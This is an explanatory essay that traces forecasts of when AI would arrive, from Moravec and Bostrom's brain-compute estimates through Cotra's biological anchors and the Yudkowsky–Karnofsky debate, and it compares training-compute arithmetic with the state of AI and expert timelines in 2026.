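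The next thousandfold increase came much sooner. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 GPUs. If they were V100s like Summit's, their 16-bit peak was about 10^18 operations per second, a little over a third of the peak of Summit, which was the fastest machine on the TOP500 list until June 2020. Bostrom had written that the delay would shrink if funders came to appreciate what AI could do, but he was thinking of public agencies, and the money came mostly from companies.

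Moravec expected AI to arrive only when suitable computers cost $1,000. This turned out wrong because, as he observed in his own paper, robots, unlike animals, can copy what they have learned, so every customer's program is "born" fully educated. A company that trains one model can therefore sell its work to millions of people, and can afford a much more expensive computer than a single worker would justify.

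### Software from an unexpected direction

Both men considered software. Bostrom listed hardware, software and input devices as the three requirements for AI, and said it was harder to predict when the software problem would be solved. In his earlier paper he made "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

He based this on evidence that the cortex is a general learning device with little built-in structure. When researchers rerouted visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one learning method works for sight, sound and touch, he argued, engineers would only need to discover a few rules and a suitable starting arrangement of neurons, and could then teach the machine like a child.

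Bostrom doubted that backpropagation was the right method. Backpropagation works backward from a network's error to find how much each connection contributed, then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error. He thought it worked well only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, because training time grew steeply with size. Backpropagation also needs a correct answer to compare with each output, which a brain rarely gets. He considered Hebbian learning more promising. In its simplest form, it strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together.

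In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network of 650,000 artificial neurons, trained by backpropagation on two graphics cards. The right label was not among the network's five best guesses for 15% of the images, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The two cards had a combined peak speed of about 3 teraflops, far below any of the main estimates of the brain's computing power.

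Language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label them. Bostrom was right that a general learning method with little built-in structure could achieve a lot, but the method that did so was the one he doubted, and it drew little on the neuroscience he was waiting for.

### The computing needed for training

A brain estimate in FLOP/s describes the cost of running a mind that has already learned. Training compute is the total number of operations it takes to produce one. Running a brain at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, takes

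10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 ≈ 10^24 operations

An exaflop machine at full use performs 10^24 operations in about 12 days.

For a language model, the usual rule is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Two are for the prediction and four for working back through the network to find the corrections. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9 = 3.2 × 10^23 operations

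This is about a third of the brain's 30-year total. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times that total. A single brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 600 years to do that much computation.

The difference between running and training shows why machines that matched a brain estimate could not produce anything like these models. The table assumes that each record holder works continuously at its Linpack speed:

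| Machine | First list at this speed | Brain, 30 years (10^24) | GPT-3 (3.2 × 10^23) | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | 230 years | 73 years | 4,600 years |
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 31 years | 10 years | 620 years |
| Summit | June 2018 | 95 days | 30 days | 5 years |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 10 days | 3 days | 210 days |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 5 days | 40 hours | 105 days |

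Training in 16-bit arithmetic would shorten the times for the last three machines several-fold, but would make little difference to Blue Gene/L's. In 2005, a laboratory that knew everything about GPT-3 could have run it on Blue Gene/L at several hundred tokens per second, memory permitting, but could not have trained it in a human lifetime.

Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, and he noted that speech programs had taken months or years to train, but he never calculated how much computation training would take. A computer 1,000 times faster than his estimate of 10^14 operations per second for the brain would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year, within a factor of seven of the computation used to train GPT-4. If he had based his forecast for AI on the training computer instead of the robot's, it would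 have required ten more doublings of computer power.

Comparing a model's training with a person's upbringing has limits. Carlsmith's main range, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, puts the brain's 30-year total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. A language model also learns from far more text than a person does. Someone who took in 20,000 words a day would reach about 220 million in 30 years, a thousandth of what GPT-3 was trained on. The 10^24 figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years.

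### How Cotra turned brain estimates into dates

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the most detailed attempt to account for training. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimates how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She then projects how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number, how quickly computing will become cheaper, and how much the richest project will spend. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the probability that this project can pay for enough operations by then.

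For the first part, Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Guide to the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Operations a brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same with feedback after hours to weeks | 30% |
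| Neural network, long horizon | The same with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | Operations in all the nervous systems of our ancestors' era, about 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training takes more than any of these.

The three neural-network anchors, with 65% of the weight, start from Carlsmith's brain estimate. Cotra assumed that the finished model would run at around 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times his central figure, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient than the brain. She then estimated how many training examples a network of that size needs, from the way existing networks improve with data. The training compute is

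FLOP/s to run the model × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term is the horizon, the length of experience the model needs before its performance can be scored. Suppose training takes 10^14 examples. If each lasts one second, the total is 10^16 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^30 operations. If each is a task that takes a day, or about 10^5 seconds, the total is 10^35. The horizon affects the total more than the brain estimate does. Going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other changes the total by a factor of 10^4, while lengthening the horizon from seconds to years changes it by 10^7 or more.

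Combining all four parts gave Cotra a median date of about 2050. She thought that reasonable assumptions could move it to 2040 or 2090.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), arguing that Cotra's report repeated a mistake that went back to Moravec. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

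He mainly argued that brains and computers use resources differently, so the amount one uses is little guide to the amount the other needs. A brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the number of operations was no better a guide, because the number needed depends on the algorithm. A researcher with a deeper understanding could use far fewer operations than the brain, while one with a poor understanding might fail however many were available.

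Cotra allowed for better algorithms by reducing the computing requirement at a steady rate. Yudkowsky objected that the important advances are new methods, and that their effect is not a steady reduction in the computation old methods need. He expected AGI to come from methods that nobody had in 2020. If so, the computation needed to reach it with 2020 methods has little to do with when it will arrive.

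Yudkowsky also mentioned "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that AI forecasts always put success 30 years away. A forecast of 2050 made in 2020 fits it exactly. The match is a reason to be suspicious of the forecast, but it isn't an argument against any step in the calculation. Yudkowsky suspected that 2050 was too late but declined to name a year.

### The replies

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the report was most useful as a rough upper limit on the date of transformative AI. If known methods would work given enough computing, and that much computing will be affordable this century, then new methods can only make the date earlier. On this reading, Yudkowsky's point about unknown methods is a reason to move the best guess earlier than 2050, but the conclusion that transformative AI is likely this century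 still holds.

The limit holds only if known methods would work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had argued for earlier dates, asked whether they would in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). He imagined what engineers could do in 2020 with a trillion times as much computing, or about 3 × 10^35 operations for one training run, and thought it would very probably be enough. People who agree can keep Cotra's method and get dates well before 2050, because they assign no probability to requirements above that number. People who think current methods lack an essential ingredient will not accept that even a trillionfold increase is enough. This disagreement is about learning algorithms, so measuring the brain's speed would not resolve it.

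### What has happened since

Training runs soon passed the lifetime anchor. Google reported using about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train its language model PaLM in April 2022, and Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. PaLM was not transformative, so matching the brain's lifetime total was not enough with the methods of 2022. Cotra had given only a 5% chance that it would be enough, and the result is little evidence against her other anchors.

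Algorithms improved faster than she had assumed. Her report had the required computing halving every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Over six years, halving every eight months reduces the requirement about 500-fold, compared with only fivefold for halving every two and a half years. The estimate covers text prediction, though, and nobody knows whether the computing needed for transformative AI falls as quickly.

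Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines* (2022). This supports Yudkowsky's suspicion that 2050 was too late, but the source of the progress fits his argument less well. Most of the gain up to 2024 came from using more data to train larger transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. This is the kind of progress Cotra's method describes.

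Since 2024, developers have also trained models to work through a problem in thousands of tokens before answering, which takes more computation per answer. A model like GPT-3 that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning would use 3.5 × 10^15 operations on one answer, about as many as a brain performs in a few seconds by Carlsmith's central estimate. A forecast based only on training compute leaves out this second way to improve performance.

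### AI systems and expert opinion in late 2026

AI systems of 2026 outperform most people at some difficult intellectual work. In September, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a figure of 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure longer times.

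Open-ended work is harder for AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Experts still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. OpenAI's *Research Acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 among its expert panel, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

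Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's panel had to predict when a system would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than automating AI research. But some of the disagreement is about AI methods. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects large language models as a path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, more computing power will not be enough without a different kind of program, which is roughly what McCarthy told Moravec in the 1970s.
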